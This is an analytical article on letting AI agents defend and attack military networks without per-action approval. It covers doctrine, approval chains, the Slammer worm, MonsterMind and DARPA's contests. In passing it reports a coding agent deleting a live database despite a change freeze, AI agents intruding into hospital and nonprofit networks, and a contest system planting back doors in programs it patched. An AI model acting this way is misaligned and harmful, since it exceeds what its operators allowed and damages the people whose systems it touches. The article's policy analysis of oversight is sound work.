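# Autonomous cyber operations in wartime: letting AI defend and attack networks without approval of each action

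## How cyber operations work and what it means to delegate them

Autonomous cyber operations are actions in computer networks that software chooses and carries out without a person approving each one. Armed forces depend on networks to move supplies, pass orders and run weapons, so they defend their own networks and, under orders, break into an opponent's. Until recently, people made most of the choices in this work, with help from simpler programs. An AI agent, a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal, can now make many of those choices itself, and commanders must decide which ones it may make alone. Delegation means authorizing a system to take a class of actions without a person approving each one. Under per-action approval, a person must agree to each consequential step before the system takes it.

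Much of the vocabulary comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the manual that the American services share. The Pentagon revised it in December 2022, but only holders of a Pentagon access card can read the new version, according to DefenseScoop's *New DoD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) still uses the basic definition of cyberspace operations as the use of cyber capabilities mainly to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace.

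### Spying, attack and whose network it is

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide actions in foreign networks into exploitation and attack, according to their effect. Exploitation includes gaining and keeping access, mapping the network, collecting information and placing tools for later use. An attack can degrade a system by a stated percentage, disrupt it completely for a set time, or destroy it for the length of a conflict. It can also manipulate information so that something fails in the physical world while the network seems to run normally. Exploitation usually works only as long as nobody notices it, but the victims of an attack eventually find out.

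Espionage and attack are separate on paper but hard to tell apart in a live network, because both begin with the same break-in. Carter, Feick and Undersander, writing in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, pointed out that the same capability can be used to exploit or to attack, and that the effects of the task cannot show which one the user intended. For example, a defender may find an implant, which is software that an intruder leaves in a system to keep access or to cause an effect later. The implant may be there to copy fuel records or to erase them. Similarly, an agent that a commander has sent only to spy may already have much of what it would need to attack. It will not always have enough, because access that suffices for collecting information may be too shallow to create an effect, as the Joint Chiefs note.

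Who owns a network matters as much as the purpose of an operation. American planners call the networks that they and their partners protect "blue". "Red" networks are those that an adversary owns or controls. Control means being able to direct a system to the exclusion of others, so a hidden foothold does not count. All other networks are "gray", and in practice most of them belong to neutral third parties, such as a hosting company whose rented server an attacker uses as a relay. Standing orders let American forces defend the military's own networks from day to day, but action in a red or gray network needs a separate mission order, even when the purpose is defensive.

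### The steps of an attack and of a defense

Participants in offensive cyber operations rarely discuss them in public, but some have talked about Operation Glowing Symphony, in which US Cyber Command, the American military's main cyber force, broke into the media arm of the Islamic State (ISIS) in 2016. NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019) drew on interviews with them, and their account follows the usual order of steps fairly closely.

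A cyber operation starts with reconnaissance, which means learning who uses a network, what runs on it and which parts matter. An operator whom NPR calls Neil spent months tracing ISIS videos back to their source and noticed that the group managed their worldwide distribution through 10 core accounts and servers. The team first got in with a phishing email, which tricks its reader into clicking on something harmful. Other intruders guess a password or use an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not allow.

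An intruder who gets into an ordinary user's machine has only that user's rights, and so looks for higher privileges, ideally an administrator's account. With an administrator's account, said General Edward Cardon, the task force's first commander, "you look like a normal IT person". At the same time, the intruder moves from one compromised computer to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Security companies watch breakout time in particular, the time between the first foothold and the first move to another machine. To keep their access (persistence), the American operators opened back doors and put malware on servers, and they searched folders for passwords and encryption keys as they went. Intruders also need command and control, the link through which they instruct the software they have placed. If a defender cuts that link, the software can do only what its makers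 set it up to do beforehand.

The last step is to produce the effect. On the first night the operators deleted files, changed passwords and locked ISIS editors out of their own accounts. In later months they caused slow downloads and dropped connections, which looked like ordinary computer trouble. Britain's National Cyber Force has a similar preference. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) explains that gradually weakening a system often achieves more than shutting it down, partly because an adversary can sometimes replace a dead system quickly.

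The defender's work has fewer steps: detect, judge, isolate and repair. Sensors raise alerts, and a person or program has to judge whether each alert is a real intrusion, how far the intrusion has spread and what the intruder is after. This is difficult because a competent intruder's actions look much like legitimate use. Isolation means cutting off a machine, blocking an address or disabling an account. Repair means removing the intruder's tools, closing the hole and rebuilding what was damaged. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs wrote that automated procedures often give a better chance of initial success than manual ones. They also advised that it can be useful to leave an intruder in place, restrict its movement and watch it for intelligence. Automatic isolation on detection rules out that option, and it alerts an intruder who has a second foothold that the defenders have found the first.

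### Who approves what

The documents in Martelle's *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018) show that approval of the operation took months. Planners briefed the general mission in April 2016. Orders to form the task force followed in May, a concept of operations in September and the authorization on November 8. By then, according to NPR, the briefings had reached the president. In Britain, senior ministers authorise operations below the threshold of armed conflict if they judge them necessary and proportionate, according to King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber*.

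Before a commander approves a mission, lawyers and intelligence officers check the target. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020), Ney, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, listed the questions its lawyers ask: what the military objective is, where the target is and what people use it for, how the operators will get in, what effect they will create, and whether it will affect civilians or public services. Intelligence officers weigh what the operation would gain against what it would expose. For example, Martelle said in an interview posted by the National Security Archive, one agency may want to knock out a server that another uses for surveillance. These checks are hard even with months to do them. CyberScoop's report on the after-action documents from Glowing Symphony described trouble vetting targets, friction between agencies and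 one occasion when the operation was nearly discovered.

Once the order came, though, nobody senior approved the individual steps. Neil said "Fire", and four teams began working through a target list that covered a three-by-seven-foot sheet of paper. After they had seized the core accounts, the work took five or six hours. When a security question about a pet's name blocked them, an analyst who had studied the account's owner for a year called out the answer, "1-2-5-7", which got them in. The command expected an update every six hours, with exceptions for internal disagreement, a change in the mission or a call from elsewhere in the military to stop.

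Mission approval was already a form of delegation to people. The order set a purpose, a set of targets and some limits, and left the rest to trained operators who were accountable for what they did. Their discretion mattered because the ISIS material sat on servers around the world alongside civilian content. The task force had spent months on small missions to prove that it could remove ISIS material without touching anything else, even on a server that also held something like hospital records. If an AI agent replaced the operators, the same commander could sign the same order after the same legal review, and a human would still have approved the operation. But a person would not necessarily be watching when the agent opened the wrong folder.

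### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role while a system runs. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision, and people may learn afterwards what happened. These terms describe what a system may do without approval, which is separate from how capable it is. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) rates security tools on a six-level scale that runs from no tools to full autonomy. A simple rule that blocks an address after ten failed passwords would rank low on that scale but usually runs without anyone approving each block, while a very capable agent can be required to get approval for every action.

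Writers use "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" inconsistently. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives automatic malware isolation as an example of work with the human out of the loop. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, would let software isolate a working machine only if a person is on the loop and the defenders have tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, a person must approve the isolation. Asking who can stop the system, and how quickly, is safer than relying on the label.

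Requiring a person to approve each action slows operations. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the work of observing and understanding to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person must handle the "decide" step. Approval can also become a formality. The article cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", whom ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China prepared changes to US government cloud systems, and escorts in the United States entered the changes, often without understanding them, so having an approved person enter every change provided very little oversight.

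Ghanem proposes moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", which fixes the class of actions the software may take and the bounds on them. Inside the envelope, the software acts in seconds or less, faster than a person can read an alert and decide, and people audit its actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope need approval or are unavailable to the software. The main test for including an action is whether the defenders can undo it soon enough. In 2018, American doctrine from the Joint Chiefs already allowed for preauthorized defensive actions, which forces could carry out manually or automatically on set triggers. Ghanem also hypothesizes that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions would catch more errors than approving every one. This is plausible because people's attention fades when a machine is usually right, but Ghanem has not tested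 it.

### What access the system receives

What a system can do within its envelope depends on its access to the network. With the least access, it reads logs, the records that computers keep of what happens on them, and ranks the alerts. It can miss things or mislead people, but it changes nothing, and Ghanem would let it run with no human watching. If it can isolate one machine, it can stop an intruder or, by mistake, take a supply clerk offline for an hour. The power to change settings across a network is much greater, because one wrong rule reaches every machine at once and may cut the connection people need to reverse it.

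Administrator credentials give the software even more power. Whoever holds them can create accounts, read nearly everything and switch off the monitoring, and so can an intruder who takes over the defending software. The highest level is authority to enter networks that belong to others. A mistake there harms strangers, possibly in a neutral country, and the defenders may be unable to repair it. Ghanem requires a person to explicitly approve each live target before it is scanned or exploited.

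An agent's access can allow actions that its instructions forbid. Ghanem cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by changing what the agent was able to do. It separated test systems from live ones, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent could only plan. For safety purposes, a military that gives an agent administrator credentials has delegated everything those credentials allow, even if its written order is only to isolate single machines.

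### An invented intrusion, from minute 0 to month 6

Ghanem compares how long a decision stays useful with how long a competent person needs to make it. If the person needs longer, a person cannot approve each action in time, and the choice is between letting the system act within set limits and not automating the action at all. The following example, with invented times, applies this comparison to an army's supply network.

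| Time | What happens | Who could decide, and what | How long the decision may take without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | A depot clerk opens an attachment and the intruder's program starts | Nobody on the defending side; no alert yet | No decision possible |
| Minute 2 | A sensor flags the program | An analyst: isolate the clerk's computer? | 23 minutes |
| Minute 25 | The intruder moves to a file server | A duty officer: cut off the server, which also schedules tonight's fuel? | 15 minutes |
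| Minute 40 | The intruder obtains an administrator's account | The network's commander: suspend all such accounts, including the defenders' own? | 3 minutes |
| Hour 3 | The intruder hides an implant on a backup server and goes quiet | The intruder's operators: where to hide, and what the implant may do alone | Days, while nobody is hunting them |
| Day 2 | Defenders find most of the intrusion and miss the implant | A commander and an intelligence officer: expel the intruder or watch? | Hours to days, if they can restrict its movement |
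| Week 3 | Investigators trace the control link to a rented server in a neutral country | The government: ask the owner, ask the neutral state, or enter the server? | About two weeks, before the intruder changes servers |
| Month 6 | In a crisis, the intruder's government considers using the implant to erase the delivery schedules | That government: approve the effect? | Weeks, if planning began early |
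| Month 6, once the command is sent | The implant starts erasing | The defenders: cut off the backup server? | Seconds |

If an analyst needs ten minutes to review an alert, there is time to approve the isolation at minute 2 only if the analyst is free, not if thirty other alerts are ahead in the queue. At minute 40 there is no time for review, so the commander must have decided beforehand whether software may suspend the accounts. The same is true of the last row. In the invented case, these urgent decisions all concern the army's own network, and most of them can be reversed. An officer can reconnect a computer or restore an account, though some work will be lost and a fuel delivery may be late. Entering the neutral server is a far more serious step, and the government has two weeks to consider it.

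Intruders have more time than defenders during almost all of an operation. They choose when to start, and until someone notices them, pausing for an hour or a day does them little harm. But if the defenders isolate machines automatically, a human operator on the attacking side who stops to think may lose the foothold.

The decision in month 6 could also have come much earlier. The Joint Chiefs distinguish effects that the operators can recall or end from effects that nobody on their side can stop after launch. Suppose one of the intruder's operators had set the implant in hour 3 to erase the schedules whenever it lost contact for a week. That operator would have made the decision, leaving their government nothing to approve in the crisis, and a broken cable could have triggered the erasure.

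## The Slammer worm, MonsterMind and the argument from speed

The standard example of an attack too fast for people is Slammer, a worm that began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread from monitors on scattered blocks of mostly unused internet addresses, where nearly all traffic is suspect. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It contained no code to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic led airlines to cancel flights, took down part of Bank of America's cash machine network and disabled data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington.

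Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random addresses. Code Red, a worm from 2001, also picked addresses at random but had to wait for each one to answer before it could send a copy. Slammer fit in a single packet and needed no answer, so a machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. Code Red's doubling time was about 37 minutes.

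### What a two-minute wait costs

While growth is exponential, the number of infected machines after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number at the start and d is the doubling time. Suppose that a sensor notices the worm and asks a duty officer for permission to block it. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a wait of 10 seconds multiplies the infected machines by 2.3, a wait of 30 seconds by about 12, and a wait of one minute by about 130. An officer who takes two minutes, which is quick for someone who must first read the alert, allows 120/8.5 doublings, or about 14. The number of infected machines grows roughly 18,000-fold. If the true doubling time was 9.5 seconds, the factor is about 6,300, and at 7.5 seconds it is about 65,000. Against Code Red, the same two minutes would have let the infection grow by about 4 percent.

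Growth like this cannot last long. If five machines had the worm when the officer began reading, 18,000-fold growth would mean 90,000 infected machines, more than the monitors counted in the whole outbreak. Any worm that picks addresses at random eventually slows down, because more of its attempts land on machines that are already infected or immune. Slammer slowed sooner, after about three minutes, because its copies were competing for bandwidth and some networks had shut down under the load. Moore and colleagues measured the 8.5-second doubling time only for the first minute, so the two-minute figure is an extrapolation that applies only while a worm still has plenty of victims left.

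People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because by then nearly every vulnerable machine had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms had to be automatic. They also pointed out that Slammer was unusually easy to filter, because its packets were easy to recognize and used a channel that little important traffic needed. If the worm had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

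Automatic defenses might not have been fast enough either. In a column two weeks after the outbreak, Bradner (2003) recalled that three of the same researchers had already shown how hard it would be to react in time to help.

### How fast intruders move now

Most attackers today are intruders who want something from a particular network, and for them the closest equivalent of a doubling time is breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, when the average was 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026). For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), a competitor, reported an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of 4 minutes. A few very slow intrusions can raise these averages, so the median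 intruder may be faster.

Tech Economy reported figures from Sophos, another security company, for a later step than breakout. In the more than 600 incidents Sophos analyzed, intruders took a median of 3.4 hours after first access to reach the server that manages a network's accounts. That leaves time for a person to review several alerts. However, CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Such intruders can take data from online services without moving to a second machine, so breakout time does not cover them.

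AI agents are shortening these times further. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 adversaries using agents within 30 days. Columbus describes a campaign against hospitals and clinics in Argentina in which an agent switched to a different approach 29 seconds after the defenses blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that such agents run about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard, but that their techniques were old. In July 2026 an agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, and it could respond to what it found in under half a second. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that even the 27-second case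 had been "human speed with better tools", and the company is now giving up breakout time as a measure.

An approval that takes two minutes uses up about 7 percent of a 29-minute breakout. Against a 27-second breakout it comes far too late.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell automated defense, and they have an interest in making people look slow. ReliaQuest's announcement compares containment "within 4 minutes" with automation to "up to 16 hours" by hand, which sets a good automated result against the worst manual one. Four minutes would also have been too slow for Slammer, which reached its full scanning rate in three. Google Cloud (2026) told government customers that human-speed triage is obsolete because one criminal group now hands a victim over to the next in a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. But Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026)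 explains much of the drop: the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the original break-in, so there is little left to hand over. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Several competing companies separately found that attacks are getting faster, so the trend is real, but the 22-second figure is poor evidence for it.

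The figures also mostly describe criminals attacking companies. A state that placed its implants before a war does not need a breakout once the war starts.

### The argument in premises

The usual argument from speed is that attacks happen at machine speed, so the defense must too. This argument depends on several unstated premises.

1. Some attacks do serious harm before a person can review an alert and approve a response.
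2. A response that comes after the harm is worth much less.
3. Software can respond in time, and its mistakes cost less than the delay would.
4. No other measure that keeps per-action approval would prevent the harm.
5. Therefore, armed forces should let software respond to attacks without per-action approval.

Slammer shows that some attacks move faster than people can respond, and AI agents are making such attacks more common. It is harder to tell how often the need for approval causes the delay. In September 2026 AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, which then published its response times. Columbus reports that detection took 19 minutes, the first response another 19 hours, and containment nine more hours. The volunteers had to gather in person before they could act. Software with permission to isolate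 machines would have saved most of those hours, but so would a night shift with the same authority. Militaries staff their important networks around the clock, so they would gain less from automation than the volunteers would.

How much a delay matters depends on what the response is for. Delay does great harm when the defenders are trying to stop a worm, because every infected machine attacks others. It matters less against an intruder who is quietly reading files, whom the defenders may even prefer to watch for a while. If the response is meant to punish the attacker or deter the next attack, a day's delay usually makes almost no difference.

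The claim about software's mistakes is the weakest of the four. Slammer was close to an ideal case for automatic filtering. An agent that logs in with a stolen password and uses the network's own tools is close to the worst case, because a program can block the agent's account in a second, but speed does not help it tell that account from a real administrator's.

There are also other ways to prevent the harm. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before Slammer, so anyone who installed it at any point in those months was safe from the worm. Moore and colleagues recommended that critical networks limit how much traffic a few machines can generate, which slows a worm without anyone having to recognize it. Much the same is true of current intrusions. In its 2026 security report, which Coker (2026) summarized in *Microsoft*, Microsoft warns that AI has cut some steps of an attack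 from days to minutes and urges defenders to invest in AI of their own. Yet the company also wrote that most of what its testers exploit "has nothing to do with AI", and blamed accounts that permanently hold too much access. Better upkeep would reduce the number of emergencies in which software has to act alone, though it would not stop every fast attack, because some use flaws that nobody has patched yet.

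When harm grows by the second and the defenders can undo a mistake, the argument from speed therefore supports letting software act on their own network before a person has reviewed the situation. This conclusion is narrower than the one the argument is usually used to support.

### Rules approved in advance

A commander can keep control of these fast decisions by making them in advance for a class of cases. American doctrine already allows such preauthorized defenses, and Ghanem's action envelope is a version of this idea. The commander then has to set the confidence threshold the software must meet before it acts.

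Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the extra damage from waiting for a person if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting at once is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that wrongly isolating a clerk's computer wastes one hour of work, while leaving a real intruder on it until someone reviews the alert leads to 50 hours of repairs. The threshold is 1/51, so the software should isolate the computer even if the alert has only a 2 percent chance of being right. For a server that schedules tonight's fuel, a false alarm might waste 40 hours and waiting for review might waste 60, so the software should be at least 40 percent sure before isolating it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same software can reasonably be allowed to isolate clerks' computers but not the server.

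But false alarms add up, so a rule that is sensible for one alert can be ruinous when applied to a thousand. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million detection leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly 140,000 leads per notification. This is not a false-alarm rate, because a lead is only a hint worth checking and one intrusion can produce many. Still, software that isolated a machine on every lead would do far more damage than the intruders. An attacker who learns the rule can also trigger it on purpose, causing the defenders to disconnect their own supply clerks.

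One remedy is to cap the number of machines the software may isolate, say at 20 in an hour, before it must ask a person. This works well against ordinary false alarms. At Slammer's doubling time, however, an infection that starts on one machine reaches 20 in about 37 seconds, so the cap would stop the software in the kind of emergency for which the commander wanted the rule. A commander can set a higher cap for attacks with a clear signature, as Slammer had, and a low one for ambiguous behavior. But there may be no good rule for a new, fast attack that looks like normal use.

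Rules approved in advance also need updating. If the laptop in the example becomes the only machine that can print movement orders, a false alarm would do more harm than before, and the threshold for isolating the laptop is now wrong. Unless someone is responsible for reviewing the rules, nobody will notice until the software isolates the laptop.

### MonsterMind and automatic retaliation

The same inequality gives a very different result for retaliation. Waiting for a person's approval does little harm, so L is close to zero. A counterattack on the wrong target could kill people or start a war, so C is enormous. The threshold is therefore close to certainty, and no sensor provides that certainty.

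A program to retaliate automatically may nevertheless have existed, at least as a plan. In August 2014, Wired magazine published an interview with Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. Snowden described a program code-named MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, its software was to watch constantly for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack. It would then block the attack automatically, as older programs already did. Snowden said it would also retaliate without any human involvement.

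The evidence for this is thin. SecurityWeek attributed the disclosure to a leaked document, but The Christian Science Monitor credited only the interviews, and the details in both reports match what Snowden told Wired. The NSA declined to discuss specifics. Wired described the program as "in the works", so even if Snowden was right about its purpose, it may never have fired back. Firing back could also have meant anything from disconnecting a server to destroying it.

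Snowden's main objection was that attackers disguise where they are. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". An attacker does not need to forge anything, because many attacks pass through the computers of people who know nothing about them. Monitors recorded 74,856 addresses from which Slammer was spreading, and all of them belonged to victims. About 43 percent were in the United States and 12 percent in South Korea. Software that counterattacked those addresses would have hit the banks and offices that the worm had just disabled, many of them in allied countries. Moore and colleagues found no trace of where the worm had started, and at the time nobody knew who had written it.

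Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014), a post on a blog about international relations, makes the simplest argument against the return fire: if the software can already block the attack, there is no good reason to strike back without a person. The post treats blocking as legally and morally unproblematic. It objects to the counterattack because American targeting doctrine has a commander choose the objective and a military lawyer check it. It adds that a programmer cannot decide in advance how much force would be proportionate to an attack that has not happened yet. This seems right for an unknown attacker. Lawyers cannot ask what people use a machine for until somebody knows which machine it is. (The post also asserts that the NSA was already using the program, which goes further than Wired did.)

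Blocking sometimes fails because a flood of traffic can fill a network's connection before reaching any filter. A defender of automatic return fire could argue that the only relief then is to stop the flood at its source, but the companies that carry the traffic can usually filter it further upstream. Having lawyers vet a list of enemy servers beforehand could help, but floods often come from thousands of hijacked machines, for which no such list can exist, and vetted servers change hands as attackers rent new ones and give up the old. A counterattack that does more than annoy the enemy also needs access to the enemy's systems, which military planners usually spend weeks or months preparing, so saving the last two minutes gains them very little.

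Deterrence is another possible reason. An adversary that knows retaliation is automatic cannot count on Washington to hesitate. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which gave the blog post its title, works on this principle. The machine in the film deters no one because its owners have kept it secret, as a reader's comment under Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) recalled, and MonsterMind was also secret.

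Two automatic systems could also trigger each other. A Techdirt reader told a story about a program that answered every suspected spam email with 50 complaints. In the story, two users of the program came into contact, and their copies began to treat each other's complaints as spam. The story has no source, but the mechanism is plausible. If two states each had software that automatically answered apparent attacks with its own, one false alarm would be enough to start an exchange that each side's software recorded as self-defense.

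Even the defensive half of MonsterMind would have had to examine all the traffic crossing the country's border to pick out hostile traffic. Snowden said the NSA would first have to get secret access to virtually all private communications coming from overseas to people in the United States, which he considered a violation of the constitutional protection against warrantless searches. Techdirt connected the program to earlier efforts by Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, who had asked financial companies to let the government into their networks to screen out harmful software. The industry's representatives declined at a meeting with intelligence officials.

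## DARPA's two contests for autonomous cyber systems, 2016 and 2025

Slammer spread through machines whose owners had gone six months without installing a patch. Such delays were normal. DARPA (2016), the Pentagon's research agency, cited an estimate that software flaws went unrepaired for ten months on average. The agency has held two contests to find out whether programs called cyber reasoning systems could find, prove and repair these flaws without human help.

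### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven systems from a field of more than 100 teams competed in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Each system ran on its own supercomputer on a stage. According to Communications of the ACM, the only data link to the outside world was a robot that changed Blu-ray discs. The systems' builders watched from a lounge and could not intervene. The final lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

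Each system defended its own copies of a set of programs and attacked its rivals' copies. The organizers had written the programs for the contest, so nobody could look up known flaws in them. The programs ran on DECREE, a tiny operating system with seven basic operations and no way to store files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the third-placed team thought this simplicity, more than anything else, made the contest possible with the technology of the time.

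Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until it crashes. Fuzzing is fast, but random changes rarely get past a check such as a password. When a check stopped the fuzzing, Mechanical Phish used symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates what it would have to be to reach a given part of the program. Symbolic execution is too slow to use alone on large programs.

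A crash suggested a flaw, but to prove it, the system had to write an exploit that took control of the program or made it reveal secret data. The organizers then ran the exploit against the rivals' copies of the program. A system built for defense therefore also had to attack. DARPA later drew on the technology for HACCS, a program for agents that enter gray networks.

Mechanical Phish had no source code, so it had to patch the compiled program directly. It added general protections throughout the program, such as checks that block common kinds of attack, instead of repairing the particular flaw. These checks took time to run.

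### What a patch cost

In each round, a system's score for each program was

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ranged from 0 for a broken program to 1 for one that did everything it should at nearly full speed. Security was 2 if no rival had exploited the program in that round and 1 if any rival had. Evaluation was 1 for a system with no working exploit and rose to 2 if its exploit worked against all six rivals. The table shows the scoring for one program in one round.

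| What happens in the round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system does everything right | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| It does nothing, and no rival has an exploit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| It does nothing, and a rival exploits the program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| It is installing a patch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Its patch holds but costs a fifth of the program's availability | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 160 |

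Installing a patch took the program offline for a round. Afterwards, the program lost points in every round if the patch had broken one of its functions or made it run more than 5 percent slower or use over 5 percent more memory. A system with no exploit of its own lost 200 points at once by patching an unattacked program, and regained 100 for each round in which the patch stopped an attack. If a rival with a working exploit would use it for ten rounds, the patch raised the system's expected score only when the chance of such an exploit was above 20 percent.

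Shellphish guessed the chance was about 70 percent, so Mechanical Phish patched every program it could. But the seven systems proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, or 24 percent, according to figures from Chris Eagle that Auto (2017) quoted on a mailing list. At that rate, a perfect patch in the ten-round example would gain about 40 points on average.

Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 sets of programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In trials on older programs, fewer than 2 percent of its patches had failed in these ways, so Team Shellphish had dropped thorough testing for the final. The team calculated that the system lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. If it had never patched anything, it would have scored 267,065 and come second instead of third. It would have won with 271,506 if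 it had patched each program only after attacking the rivals' copies.

The worst moment for Shellphish's system came after it patched one program in round 39. The measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply, so the system followed its rule for slow patches and withdrew them all, which took each program offline again. In the next two rounds it earned about 1,100 points a round, while most of its rivals earned nearly 2,900. Shellphish concluded that the contest's measurements of one program had interfered with those of the others, and two other teams had the same trouble. A person would probably have wondered why every program had slowed down at once, but the system could only apply the threshold its makers had approved in advance, even though the data was bad.

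Mechanical Phish also hid a back door in every program it patched, so that it could break into any rival that copied the patch. The tactic made sense under the contest's rules, but on a working network it would leave a back door in every program the software was supposed to protect.

### An entrant that did nothing

A blogger, fuzyll (2016), used DARPA's data to work out what an entrant would have scored if it had connected to the contest and then done nothing. For every round, fuzyll gave this entrant 100 points for each program that any system had exploited and 200 points for each of the others. Its total was 258,500. Only Mayhem, with 270,042, and Xandra, with 262,036, scored higher. The other five systems scored lower, so the inactive entrant would have won the third prize of $750,000.

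fuzyll gave two caveats. The calculation trusts the organizers' scoring of each round, which fuzyll could not fully check. Some exploits may also have failed only because every rival had already patched the program, and those exploits would have worked against an entrant that never patched. Team Shellphish thought that there were probably few such cases, because Mayhem had patched only ten programs. Shellphish's own estimate for an idle entrant was lower, at 255,678, because it assumed that a program stayed exploited once anyone had broken it. That would still have been good enough for third place.

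The idle entrant did well because the attackers were weak. If rivals had exploited every program in every round, it would have earned only 142,200 points, and good patches would have been worth far more. fuzyll considered the contest's design sound and argued that the result reflected the difficulty of the task and the incompleteness of the systems. That seems right, but it also means that the value of automatic patching in 2016 is weak evidence of its value against today's much stronger attackers.

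Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, was idle for much of the contest. It crashed more than halfway through, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. Shellphish found that Mayhem submitted its last successful attack in round 49, and fuzyll reported that it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because data was taking too long to reach it. By fuzyll's figures, Mayhem built a lead of about 11,700 points in the first 30 rounds over what an idle entrant would have scored, then lost about 160 points of that lead over the remaining 66 rounds. From round 71 to round 94, it earned exactly as much as the idle entrant would have.

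The stall did Mayhem little harm because its programs kept running without it. An autonomous defender on a real network might have disconnected a dozen machines before it crashed, leaving them disconnected until a person noticed.

Over the following days, Mayhem played against 14 human teams in the hacking contest at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference. It came last with 72,047 points, close behind the next team's 73,368 but far below the winners' 113,555. The organizers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams many times during the game. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Mayhem's maker, ForAllSecure, blamed technical problems and the contest's format, which used about a dozen hard programs instead of roughly a hundred easier ones. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, had said beforehand that anything better than last place would be shocking.

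In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker had also called the machines' contest "clear proof of principle" that defense at machine speed was possible. The machines found, proved and patched flaws in unfamiliar programs without help. One found a recreated flaw from the Sendmail email software that researchers had studied because automatic tools kept missing it. But only two of the seven machines defended and attacked well enough to do better than they would have by doing nothing.

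### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and moved to real software. Entrants searched open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and could use large language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), wrote that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. Teams could no longer intervene once they had deployed their systems, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

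The fullest study of the final, in *SoK*, is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organizers and members of competing teams. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The scored projects contained 63 planted flaws. Experts had modeled most of these on old flaws, rather than copying them, so that the language models would not simply reproduce memorized answers.

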